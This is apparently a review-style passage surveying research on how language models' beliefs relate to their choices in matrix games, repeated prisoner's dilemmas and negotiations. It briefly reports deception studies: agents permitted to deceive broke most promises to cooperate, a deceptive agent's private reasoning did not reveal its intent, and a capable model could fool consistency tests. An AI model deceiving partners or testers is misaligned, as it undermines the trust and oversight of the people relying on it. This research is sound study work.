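*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) defines the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient as the correlation between the changes in a model's log odds and the changes that Bayes' rule requires. A model whose updates are always half the required size still gets a perfect correlation, so Sobotka and colleagues also measured the size of the updates.

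Early in the matrix games, the internal beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B changed by about the right amount, but later they changed too little. Across the three models, the coefficient for internal beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Stated beliefs followed Bayes' rule less closely than internal beliefs from the start, and they also got worse.

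Reasoning before answering seems to fix much of this when the problem is well defined. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on identifying invented classes of protein from experimental results, so the models couldn't rely on remembered facts. Without reasoning, models generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the correct probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they closely approximated answers that have no exact formula. But those tasks supply a fixed list of possible answers, while an agent facing an unfamiliar partner usually has to come up with the possible strategies itself.

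### From belief to move

Sobotka and colleagues measured the gap between models' beliefs and actions in points by calculating the best response to each model's internal belief about how often its partner would play A. In about 95% of matrix games, this response had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play.

The size of the loss is more informative than how often it occurs, because a model that gave the better move a 99% probability would still count as falling short. The loss was large. On a scale where random play scores 0 and optimal play 100, Llama 3.1 70B scored about 34. Playing the best responses to its own internal beliefs would have closed 96.2% of the remaining distance to optimal play. Counting only each model's most probable move led to the same conclusion.

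Misjudging the partner cannot explain all of this, because the payoffs are random, and in about half of such games the same move is better whatever the partner does. In the example prompt that Sobotka and colleagues print, for instance, B earns 9.6 instead of 4.2 if the partner plays A, and 7.9 instead of 4.4 if the partner plays B. Since the models fell short in about 95% of all games, they must have fallen short in at least nine-tenths of the games where one move was always better. Much of the gap therefore looks like a failure to compare payoffs, which would also explain why Llama 3 did badly even when it was told the partner's next move in its prompt.

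The names of the moves also influenced the choice. Llama 3.1 70B often gave the best response to its internal belief a probability above 0.9 when that response was called A, but a much lower probability when it was called B. The model favored the letter A even when the researchers listed B first.

Writing the models' internal beliefs into the prompt changed their choices considerably and reduced the preference for A, but it didn't reliably raise payoffs, just as social chain-of-thought hadn't reliably helped Mixtral. In bargaining, too, an agent may know what the other side wants and still fail to use that knowledge.

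### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Steering tests whether an internal belief affects a model's move. The researchers scale up the probe's weights and add them to the model's activations while it runs, which pushes the belief in a chosen direction. In poker, for instance, they can push the model towards believing that another player holds a higher card, then check whether it plays more as it would if that player did hold one.

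In the matrix games, steering brought the models' choices closer to the target in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Results were close to chance for gpt-oss 20B in poker and for all the models in The Chameleon. The Chameleon result is hard to interpret because it relied on the same crude method that had failed to read the secret word accurately.

These weak effects could mean that the probe detects information the model doesn't use, and that something else in the model determines its move. The model might then be responding sensibly to a bad belief, and the apparent belief-action gap would be a failure to form the right belief.

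Sobotka and colleagues reply that they define an internal belief as whatever a linear probe can recover when the model chooses, whether or not the model uses it. The failure they mean is playing badly even though accurate information is available at that point. They add that the information is easy to reach, because every later part of the model begins with the same kind of weighted sum as the probe. The information also remained decodable in the final layers. The payoff comparison doesn't depend on steering, and it gave the same pattern for stated beliefs.

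The reply shows that the models waste useful information, but not whether they fail at forming beliefs or at acting on them, and the researchers leave that open. The payoff comparison uses the partner's probability of playing A, which a simple predictor could recover almost as well from the raw moves. The "belief" in that test may therefore be little more than a stored record of past moves. The games in which one move is always better are stronger evidence that the models choose badly, because no belief about the partner could justify the other move.

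### Newer models

Models of this size are weak by the standards of late 2026. Sobotka and colleagues chose them because probing requires access to a model's internal activity, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide for their commercial models. For commercial models, the researchers could only repeat the tests that use stated beliefs. They ran these tests on GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026) without reasoning, and on GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) with reasoning.

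| Test in matrix games | Open-weight models | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the partner's type, from one step to two | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises |
| Agreement with Bayes' rule over many rounds | Declines | Declines | Declines more slowly |
| Preference for a letter | Llama 3.1 70B favours A | Favours B | Mostly absent |
| Games in which acting on its own belief would pay more, two moves | About 95% (internal beliefs) | 8.5% (stated beliefs) | No result |
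| The same, three moves | No result | 28.1% (stated beliefs) | No result |

It makes sense that the reasoning models improved from one step to two if they can combine the steps, because the red and blue rounds give them a second pair of strategies for telling the types apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote out its beliefs about the partner while reasoning, which may have helped it avoid the letter bias.

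The payoff comparison didn't include either reasoning model, so it doesn't show whether reasoning would close the gap that GPT-5.4 mini still has with three moves.

### Checking stated beliefs against choices

Outside games, models' choices can conflict with their stated beliefs. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probability of future events. They then showed the models a prediction market's odds and asked them to place bets that would maximize a stated goal. At most 79% of any model's bets went in the direction its belief implied, and the GPT models often bet the opposite way in a majority of cases.

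GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models bet perfectly on a fair coin when the market had the odds wrong, so they could do the arithmetic when they knew the probability. A forecaster might reasonably move its estimate towards the market's odds, since they are evidence, but this wouldn't normally reverse its bet. For example, a model that revises its estimate from 70% to 50% after seeing a market price of 40% should still bet that the event will happen.

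Alternatively, the models may have bet on the more likely outcome rather than the underpriced one. A forecaster that gives an event a 60% chance should bet against it if the market price implies 80%. A bet on a fair coin can't reveal this mistake because neither side is more likely.

Pal and colleagues found similar lapses when models could look up the answer to a trivia question. Models often didn't search even when they reported almost no confidence in their own answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' confidence was informative, but that they kept answering even when wrong answers were penalized heavily and abstaining would have been better.

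These tests depend on knowing the model's goal, which is often unclear in a mixed-motive game. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests that don't require knowing the goal, and applies them to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical diagnosis tasks.

One test checks whether a model's choices contain information that its stated belief leaves out. For example, if a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% risk of a disease but diagnoses it more often in the group that turns out to have it more often, its choices reflect something that its stated probability doesn't. The other test checks whether choices shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises.

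All 16 combinations of model and task failed the information test. Knowing Llama 4 Scout's choice as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15%. The reduction was about 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and the two versions of GPT-5. Choices shifted consistently with stated beliefs in nine combinations and clearly violated the rule in only one. So the stronger models' stated beliefs were incomplete but still useful guides to their choices. Yamin and colleagues point out that passing both tests wouldn't prove that a model reports its beliefs honestly, because a sufficiently capable model could deceive the tester and still pass.

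The most recent study, Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), includes a hidden-role game. They gave nine models transcripts of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a secret werewolf among them. For each transcript, they asked 16 questions about one player, some about the probability that the player was the werewolf and others about decisions such as whether to vote the player out. They then tested whether a single number, fitted to some of the answers and interpreted as the model's belief, could predict other answers.

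For the most capable models, predictions based on this number ranked answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time across Werewolf and two other tasks. One direct question about the probability provided over 90% of that predictive power for the best models. Weaker models were less predictable, and their choices depended more on wording. They often required a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the decision as a bet, even though the payoffs were equivalent. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models for which Smolin and Wilder plot these thresholds, came closest to following the instructions regardless of wording.

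They also found that Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reached different conclusions when they reasoned about the same case several times. About half the variation in the models' stated probabilities depended on which reasoning they wrote. When beliefs and choices come from separate conversations, an apparent belief-action gap can therefore arise because the model based its choice on a different belief from the one it stated. This is less of a concern for Sobotka and colleagues' open-weight models, which answered without reasoning and with random variation switched off.

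A model can hold a coherent but wrong belief and consistently vote against an innocent player. The Werewolf decisions were also single judgments about a transcript, so the models never had to consider how other players would react to an accusation.

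## How do agents misread one another in repeated dilemmas?

In a repeated game, each agent's next move is partly a reaction to what the other has done, so an agent can predict that move correctly and still not know how the other would react to a different choice. After a run of mutual defection, for example, both agents correctly expect another defection, but neither finds out whether the other would have responded to an offer to cooperate.

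### GPT-4 after one defection

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games against each other and against scripted partners. The 2025 version also includes games against people. The models had to name a move without reasoning first, and the researchers switched off random variation. Across 1,224 games between the models, the models scored well in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, which reward self-interest, and worse in games where the players had to coordinate.

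One scripted partner in the prisoner's dilemma defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. Changing the labels, the order of the options or the unit of payment made no difference.

Defecting was GPT-4's best response to a partner that cooperated whatever GPT-4 did, although it looks like a grudge. When told in advance exactly what this partner would do, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds.

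The same rule does badly against a partner that defects once and then plays tit-for-tat. With the payoffs given earlier, an agent that cooperates in the first round and then defects earns 50 points over the last nine rounds, compared with 72 if it keeps cooperating. The two partners look identical after one round, so we can't tell from GPT-4's refusal to forgive whether it misread its partner.

GPT-4 started cooperating again in round three when its prompt included a warning that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. The other player defected just as before, but GPT-4 now had an innocent explanation for it.

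In the battle of the sexes game described earlier, GPT-4 failed to take turns with a scripted partner that began with GPT-4's preferred option. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict this partner's moves, it predicted the pattern correctly from round five onwards, or from round three if they presented the game as one between two strangers.

In the original test of social chain-of-thought, they then asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. GPT-4 began taking turns in round six. It earned 10 points when both players chose its favourite option and 7 when both chose the other. Sticking to its favourite for all ten rounds earns 50 points, taking turns from round six earns 71, and taking turns from the start earns 85. The prompt therefore helped GPT-4 use a prediction it could already make, although Riemer and colleagues found no such benefit for Mixtral. Because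 random variation was turned off, GPT-4's improvement is also little more than the result of a single game.

### How one probe ended cooperation

A defection is harder to interpret when it might be an accident. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, studied this with Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from 2025. In their prisoner's dilemma, players scored 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, it scored 5 and the other 0. In each round, a player's move had a 10% chance of being the opposite of what it intended, and the prompt warned both players that such slips happen. The games lasted 30 rounds, but the researchers told the agents only that each round had a 70% chance of leading to another.

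In one game, two agents were instructed only to maximize their own points and could not communicate. They cooperated for the first few rounds. In round 6, one defected to "probe the opponent's strategy", which it called a "calculated risk". Each then responded to the other's latest move, so one returned to cooperating just as the other retaliated. By round 20, each had decided that the other was "unlikely to return to a cooperative strategy", and both defected until the end.

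Two players that follow tit-for-tat exactly can get into the same trouble. This is a simplified example, not a record of the Gemma game.

| Round | Player A | Player B | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Both earn 3 |
| 6 | Defects | Cooperates | A probes |
| 7 | Cooperates | Defects | Each copies the other's last move |
| 8 | Defects | Cooperates | Each copies again |
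| 9 | Defects | Defects | A meant to cooperate but slipped |
| 10 | Defects | Defects | Each copies, and both earn 1 |

Every intended defection after round 6 is a reply to a defection by the other player. But an agent that looks only at its partner's last move will see hostility and miss its own part in causing it.

Exact tit-for-tat players would eventually get out of this pattern, because another slip would break it. The Gemma agents were less forgiving. Tirapongprasert and colleagues compared their moves with a library of known strategies and found that the silent agents played most like harsher versions of tit-for-tat. One such strategy defects if its partner defected in either of the last two rounds, and another does so if its partner defected in any of the last three, so a single cooperative move isn't enough to restore cooperation with either.

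The researchers also ran games in which each agent sent its partner a one-sentence message every round. In their example, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it was defecting this round but hoped both would cooperate from then on. Both resumed cooperating in round 18 and mostly continued.

That example is more encouraging than the full sample, which had 15 games for each pairing of agents, with and without messages. After a round of mutual defection, agents with the neutral instructions returned to cooperation 9% of the time without messages and still only 22% of the time with them.

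The agents also scored lower than they could have. With 10% of moves going wrong, two agents that always try to cooperate average 2.89 points a round, and two that always try to defect average 1.29. Pairs of neutral agents averaged 2.33 in a payoff table that appears to cover the games with messages. Agents that the researchers had told to care about their partner's payoff as much as their own, but to defend themselves against exploitation, averaged only 1.90 with each other. The instruction to care about their partner evidently didn't stop them from retaliating.

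Messages helped because the neutral agents were honest, breaking only 1.1% of their promises to cooperate. Agents with permission to deceive broke 84%, and pairs that included a deceiver tended to end up in mutual defection. In a four-player game where the group couldn't exclude a free-rider, a deceiver playing with three benevolent agents earned 7.13 points a round with messages, compared with 3.76 without them.

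### What pessimism costs

Suppose two agents with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are stuck in mutual defection, and one of them considers cooperating. If its partner defects again, the agent gets 0 instead of 1, so the offer costs 1 point now. If the partner is playing tit-for-tat, it will cooperate in the next round, and both can then earn 3 a round instead of 1. Over n later rounds this gains the agent 2n points. If q is the chance that the partner is playing tit-for-tat, the offer pays when

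2nq > 1, or q > 1/(2n).

With ten rounds left, giving up on a partner is a mistake if q, the probability that the partner will cooperate again, exceeds 5%. An agent can therefore be wrong to give up even when it correctly judges that its partner is unlikely to cooperate again.

The true threshold is higher because the players move at the same time. The agent has to cooperate a second time before it sees how its partner responded to the first move, so it loses 2 points if the partner never resumes cooperating. That raises the threshold to 2/(2n + 1), or 9.5% when n is 10.

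It rises further if the partner needs to see several cooperative moves in a row. The table gives the lowest chance of success at which the attempt is worth making, assuming that neither agent makes a move by mistake and that the partner defects for good if the attempt fails.

| Cooperative moves needed to win the partner back | Ten more rounds after the first offer | 70% chance of each further round |
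|---|---|---|
| One (tit-for-tat) | 9.5% | 32% |
| Two | 16% | 58% |
| Three | 24% | 96% |

The right-hand column shows what the Gemma agents knew. A 70% chance of continuing means only 2.3 more rounds on average, so an agent has little time to make up what it loses by making an offer. If its partner needs three cooperative moves, the agent would have to be almost certain of success for an offer to be worthwhile.

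The two silent agents may have been less irrational than they look. Each lost about 2 points in every round of mutual defection, and the game went on for ten rounds after they stopped trying to cooperate. But they had no reason to expect it to last that long, and each faced a partner that was slow to forgive. A believable message makes offering to cooperate less risky, because the agent can learn without first losing points that its partner is willing to cooperate.

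### Longer memories

If agents react to old defections for too long, forgetting them might help. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Memory Curse* by varying how many past rounds the prompt listed, from none to 80. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds and were told that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another. The study covered seven open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B, in four games.

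In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, agents cooperated less with 80 rounds of history than with two. The drop ranged from 3 to 85 percentage points. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, only two of the seven models showed this drop. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 92.1% to 20.6%, and Mistral 7B's from 96.9% to 85.3%. The other five almost always cooperated when they could see at least one past round.

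GPT-OSS-20B's average score in that game fell from 189 points a round to 114, where mutual cooperation scores 200 and mutual defection scores 100. Because the game was very likely to continue, offering to cooperate was worthwhile if there was even a 2% chance that the partner was playing tit-for-tat. If the partner would cooperate only after three cooperative moves in a row, a 4% chance was enough. Pessimism about the partner is much harder to justify here than in a game likely to end within a few rounds.

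Liu and colleagues conclude that a long history weakens an agent's intention to cooperate rather than making it more suspicious. They base this partly on word frequencies in the agents' written reasoning. As the history grew from two rounds to 80, cooperative words such as "trust" and "mutual" became 57% less frequent in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, and defensive words such as "betray" and "risk" also became slightly less frequent.

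But word counts can't distinguish an agent's intentions from its beliefs about its partner. An agent that expects its partner to defect has little reason to write about mutual benefit, even if it would like them both to cooperate. One of the researchers' word lists, meant to capture reasoning focused on the past and on risk, includes "likely to defect", which is a prediction about the partner.

They also replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds of a trust game with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. The game gives each player 10 for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection. In a separate test with real histories, they had the models choose without reasoning. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves.

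| Model | 2 rounds of history | 80 rounds | 80 rounds, 78 invented | 80 rounds, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 84.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 36.3 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.0 | 2.2 | 87.9 | 10.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

The edited history was as long as the real one, so the collapse depended on what the history contained and not only on its length. A change of belief could explain this result as well as a change of intention could, because an agent that sees 78 rounds of cooperation has good reason to expect more. The invented rounds also showed the agent itself cooperating, so it may have continued its own pattern without considering its partner.

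Removing the reasoning step restored full cooperation in Llama 3.3 70B but made Gemma 3 12B cooperate even less, so the table suggests that the effect of reasoning depends heavily on the model. Liu and colleagues say reasoning generally makes the problem worse, and Shirado (2025) similarly found that groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and gained less over repeated rounds.

In another version of the trust game, one agent could see two past rounds and the other could see 80. The agent with the longer memory cooperated less in all five models tested. With Llama 4 Scout, it cooperated 4.2% of the time and its partner 32.3%, so it wasn't just matching its partner's behaviour. We can't tell from cooperation rates whether it underestimated its partner's willingness to cooperate or recognised that willingness and exploited it.

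The best evidence for a change of intention comes from further training. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from a public goods game, in which three players choose whether to contribute to a shared pool. With 80 rounds of history, the retrained model cooperated at least 95% of the time in all four games, although it was trained on only one of them. The researchers didn't select the examples by their final move, but 98% of the forward-looking reasoning ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to cooperate with anyone, which works well when every partner is a copy of itself.

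Some of the agents' published reasoning suggests a third explanation, that an agent predicts its partner's next move correctly but treats the partner's behaviour as fixed. With two rounds of history in the trust game, Gemma 3 12B switched to cooperation in round 3, partly because its partner might then start cooperating more. In round 256 of a game with 80 rounds of history, it described its partner's behaviour as "unwavering" and saw no reason to change its own. But the partner was another copy of Gemma looking at the same record, and may have been defecting for the same reason.

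GPT-OSS-20B got stuck in a slightly different way. With 20 rounds of history in the public goods game, it decided to contribute only after both other players had contributed together. If all three players adopt that rule, none of them will be the first to contribute.

These passages suggest that the agents predict a partner's moves without considering how the partner will react to their own, but they are a few selected examples, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure what the agents expected. To distinguish misreading from other causes of defection, they could have asked each agent how its partner would respond if the agent cooperated now and if it defected. An agent that gave the same answer to both questions would be misreading its partner, while one that expected cooperation to bring cooperation but still defected would be defecting for another reason.

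### What models write about their opponents

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, collected a written reason for each of nearly 32,000 moves in prisoner's dilemma tournaments. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, all small or old by the standards of late 2026. In most tournaments they played mainly against scripted strategies, and more successful players had more copies in the next phase.

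Two language models classified a random tenth of the reasons. Where they agreed, about three quarters of the reasons from both the OpenAI and the Gemini models involved some modelling of the opponent. But one classifier looked for an explicit hypothesis, such as that the opponent was playing tit-for-tat, while the other also accepted reasons that responded only to the opponent's last move. "They defected, so I will defect" would pass the looser test, though an agent can follow that rule without considering why its partner defected.

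Some reasons were much better than that. A Gemini model played against a script that alternated between cooperating and defecting, and noticed that the script kept alternating even while the model defected five times in a row. This was good evidence that the script wasn't reacting to it. The model predicted that the script would defect next, and defected too. The silent Gemma agents needed to compare their partner's moves with their own in the same way, which might have shown them that their partner was reacting to them.

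The models' moves often followed from their written reasoning, even when it was wrong. An OpenAI model playing against a random opponent wrote that both had cooperated in all four rounds, although the opponent had just defected. The model then cooperated. In a tournament where each round had a 75% chance of being the last, a Gemini model calculated an average match length of four rounds instead of the correct 1.33, and cooperated on that basis. Gemini defected in nearly every other case in that tournament.

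Payne and Alloui-Cros take such mistakes as evidence that the models' written reasons shape their moves. They also report that after an opponent's defection, the OpenAI models retaliated 76.2% of the time when their reasons modelled the opponent and never when they didn't. For Gemini, the figures were 96.6% and 84.9%. The OpenAI difference is large, but the group with no retaliation contains only about 23 of the sampled reasons. The history of the game could also explain both the modelling and the retaliation, because an opponent that defects repeatedly gives a model more to write about and more cause to retaliate.

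An agent's written reasoning can also fail to reveal its intentions. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the words in a deceptive Gemma agent's private reasoning to classify whether it meant to keep a promise to cooperate. The classifier did no better than chance, but the test was weak because the agent had really intended to cooperate in only 25 cases.

More forgiving play also didn't reliably earn more. In one tournament where each round had a 10% chance of being the last, GPT-4o mini cooperated 15.5% of the time after an opponent had exploited it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only 3.4% of the time. Yet they scored almost the same, at 2.80 and 2.79 points a move. Both kept cooperating more than 99% of the time after mutual cooperation, so they seldom had anything to forgive when playing opponents that also cooperated.

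When the researchers kept putting a random player back into the tournament, GPT-4o mini's forgiveness rate rose to 23.4% and Gemini's to 11.0%. In a tournament where 12 of the 20 starting players were language models, GPT-4o mini forgave 47.3% of the time, Claude 3 Haiku 62.6% and Gemini 9.1%. The models may have been adjusting to the other players, or they may have faced different sequences of moves.

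Each of those three models started that last tournament with four copies. Gemini, the least forgiving, finished with six, Claude, the most forgiving, with five, and GPT-4o mini with three. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so chance could explain differences this small.

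## Does knowing the other side's priorities make an agent a better negotiator?

An agent stuck in mutual defection has to guess how its partner would respond to an offer to cooperate, but in a negotiation, researchers can remove some of the guesswork by telling the agent what its partner wants. When the negotiation covers many issues at once, this has mostly helped the partner. If agents bargain badly because they misjudge their partners, the information should have helped the agent instead.

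### Trading across issues

Suppose a buyer and a seller have to agree on a delivery date and a payment date. The buyer gets 8 points if it gets exactly the delivery date it wants, and 2 if it gets exactly the payment date it wants. The seller gets 2 points for delivery and 8 for payment.

| Agreement | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They split both issues evenly | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Each concedes the issue it values less | 8 | 8 | 16 |
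| The buyer gets its way on delivery, and they split payment | 9 | 4 | 13 |

An agreement is Pareto efficient if no other agreement would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Splitting everything evenly isn't Pareto efficient, even though it looks fair, because both sides would do better by trading one issue for the other.

A side's reservation value is the lowest payoff it would accept. If the seller's is 4, a buyer that knows this could hold out for the agreement in the bottom row. That agreement is also Pareto efficient, since the seller could gain only if the buyer lost, even though the combined payoff is smaller.

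A buyer that knows the seller's priorities can find the trade that gives each side a payoff of 8. To get 9, the buyer also has to know how little the seller will accept and convince the seller that no better offer is coming.

### A car sale with ten terms

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had pairs of agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, trade-in value, model, warranty and service. For each negotiation, the researchers randomly chose how much each side cared about each term. They scored each side's result from 0, its reservation value, to 1, its ideal deal.

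Some agents received a list that rated their partner's preferences as critical, important or flexible. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, with the list going to neither side, the buyer, the seller or both. Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, and the researchers then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

| Who received the list | Qwen3: buyer | Qwen3: seller | Qwen3: no deal | DeepSeek-R1: buyer | DeepSeek-R1: seller | DeepSeek-R1: no deal |
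|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.640 | 0.411 | 11% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.627 | 0.448 | 5% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.710 | 0.395 | 10% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.681 | 0.440 | 8% |

When only the Qwen3 seller had the list, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. Joint welfare, the sum of the two scores, rose only slightly, from 1.096 with no lists to 1.148 when both sides had one.

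The agents had absorbed the information in the lists. Both models reason in writing before each offer, and another language model extracted every statement about what the partner wanted. A statement counted as correct if it named one of the partner's five strongest preferences and got the direction right. By the middle of the negotiation, accuracy was around 0.7 for informed agents, well above that of uninformed agents, although it rose more slowly for sellers. One informed buyer named the seller's top three priorities before anyone had made an offer. It also noted which terms the seller cared little about, calling them "areas I can push on".

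The researchers had told these agents the other side's priorities, so their accuracy scores are little evidence of how well the models infer preferences, but they do show that the agents retained the correct information while they bargained. Uninformed agents had to infer the priorities, and they did better than chance.

To see how agents used information about the other side's priorities, the researchers compared each offer with the same agent's previous one. They counted a change as a concession if it moved a term in the direction the agent believed its partner wanted. They also calculated the agent's own gain, the average movement in its favour on its top priorities.

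For example, suppose a seller's top three priorities are a high price, late delivery and a low trade-in value. It cuts its price from $40,000 to $37,000, a tenth of the permitted price range. If nothing else changes, its gain is −0.1/3, or about −0.03. If it asks in return for later delivery, by three-tenths of the permitted delivery range, its gain is (0.3 − 0.1)/3, or about 0.07.

When Qwen3 agents made concessions, their own gain was usually close to zero or negative. When only one side had the list of the other's priorities, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

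However, this measure can fail to register a good trade. In the two-issue example, suppose the buyer starts from an even split and gives up payment to win delivery. It moves half the range in its own favour on delivery and half the range against itself on payment, so its measured own gain is zero, although its payoff rises from 5 to 8. The measure doesn't account for how much each issue is worth to the buyer, or for what the partner gives back in its next offer.

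The final deals are better evidence that sellers gave things away. When the two sides wanted different options for terms such as the model or warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that gave way on the model or interior didn't get a higher price. Their average price differed by less than $1,000 from the average in deals where the buyer gave way.

### How much did the informed seller lose?

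The seller's loss of 0.044 could easily be chance. The two averages have standard errors of 0.018 and 0.019, so the loss is only 1.7 times its own standard error of about 0.026, assuming the negotiations were independent. With DeepSeek-R1 the seller lost 0.016, less than half its standard error. The buyer's gain is much more certain, at about three standard errors with either model. So informing the seller improved the deals buyers got, with no sign of a benefit to the seller.

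These averages appear to leave out negotiations that failed. With Qwen3, informing the seller raised the share of failures from 13% to 22%. If each failure counts as 0, informing the seller helped neither side, since the buyer's average barely changed, from 0.566 to 0.561, and the seller's fell from 0.388 to 0.314. With DeepSeek-R1, the failure rate hardly changed, and the buyer still gains about 0.07 when failures are counted the same way.

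The failure rates are also unreliable. Cosentino and colleagues tested Qwen3 without lists in two separate experiments, and 13% of negotiations failed in one and 5% in the other. A rise of nine percentage points is therefore weak evidence that informed sellers drove buyers away.

The researchers also set a very demanding standard for strategic use of information. They argue that a strategic agent would push its partner down to the least the partner would accept. But the partner can refuse and make its own demands, and the list didn't include that minimum, so an informed agent could have bargained well and still fallen far short of that result. It is more surprising that the agent got no measurable benefit from the list.

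### The first price

If agents were trading across issues, a buyer that cared a lot about price would tend to get a lower one and concede more on other terms. Cosentino and colleagues looked for this pattern in 123 negotiations over the same model of sedan. The final price depended only weakly on how much either side cared about price, but strongly on the first price proposed. This is anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later judgments towards it.

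Experiments that vary the opening price suggest that it affects the final price, which the correlation alone doesn't establish. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) had a seller open at either $550 or $520 for a camera, and the higher opening generally led to a higher final price. Final prices were lower still when the buyer made the first offer.

Stronger reasoning may reduce the anchoring effect. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) tested a GPT-4o seller that opened high against two buyers, GPT-4o and o1, an early reasoning model. In 35 of 50 selected cases, o1 reached a lower price than GPT-4o did. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller opened at $2,850, and GPT-4o settled at $2,400 and o1 at $1,950. GPT-4o's satisfaction ratings didn't seem to reflect the money it lost to anchoring. Compared with negotiations without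 the high opening, the model paid more but reported greater satisfaction in 32 of 50 cases.

An agent that doesn't know how low a seller will go can reasonably give some weight to the seller's opening price as a clue. The lack of a link with priorities in the car sales is harder to excuse, because each agent knew which terms mattered most to it.

### Requiring a trade

Perhaps the agents knew what to trade but needed to be prompted to propose it. Cosentino and colleagues tested this by making both agents fill in a plan before every offer. The plan had to name a term to concede, a term to demand in return, and a package that combined them.

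The table gives the results for Qwen3, again with 100 negotiations per condition. The middle column gives the average distance between the final scores and the nearest Pareto-efficient deal, so lower is better.

| Condition | Distance from an efficient deal | No deal |
|---|---|---|
| No lists, no plan | 0.084 | 5% |
| No lists, plan required | 0.095 | 5% |
| Both have lists, no plan | 0.053 | 13% |
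| Both have lists, plan required | 0.058 | 20% |

The plans didn't make deals more efficient, with or without the lists. DeepSeek-R1 showed no clear benefit either. In one Qwen3 negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered to include accessories if the allowance went back down to $5,000. Each proposal made sense alone, but the seller had rejected the higher allowance the buyer had just asked for and ignored the down payment.

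This was a fairly weak test of whether instructions can help, because the basic prompt already told every agent to concede flexible items to win critical ones. The plan made agents spell out that trade, but it didn't ask them to consider how the partner would respond or to compare several packages before choosing one.

The lists themselves made deals more efficient. The distance fell from 0.084 to 0.053 with Qwen3, and from 0.109 to 0.074 with DeepSeek-R1. So the agents were using what they knew about each other, at least to find less wasteful deals, but they were much worse at using it to get a larger share.

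### When the information is a price limit

Knowing the other side's limit has looked more useful in negotiations over a single price. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a model now several generations old, bargain over one item. When both sides knew each other's limits and were told to close quickly, the price favoured the seller, which made the first offer. If the seller would accept as little as $1,000 and the buyer would pay up to $2,000, the results correspond to a price of about $1,780. When only the buyer knew the other side's limit, the price was about $1,500, halfway between the two limits.

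In Deng and colleagues' experiment, the buyer knew the seller's limit in both conditions, and only the seller's knowledge of the buyer's limit changed. They conclude that the buyer exploited its information advantage, but the comparison shows that the seller did better when it had more information, a result that Cosentino and colleagues didn't find.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had language models bargain over a price with a simulated partner whose behaviour followed known rules, and varied the information the models received one step at a time. The table shows how much of the available surplus (the gap between the two sides' limits) each model captured when it saw the partner's offers but no written messages. A failed negotiation counts as zero.

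| What the prompt revealed about the partner | GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.8% | 20.1% |
| The rules that all simulated partners follow | 61.0% | 16.5% |
| Also which type of partner this was | 60.8% | 14.1% |
| Also its urgency and its bargaining stance | 63.6% | 14.5% |
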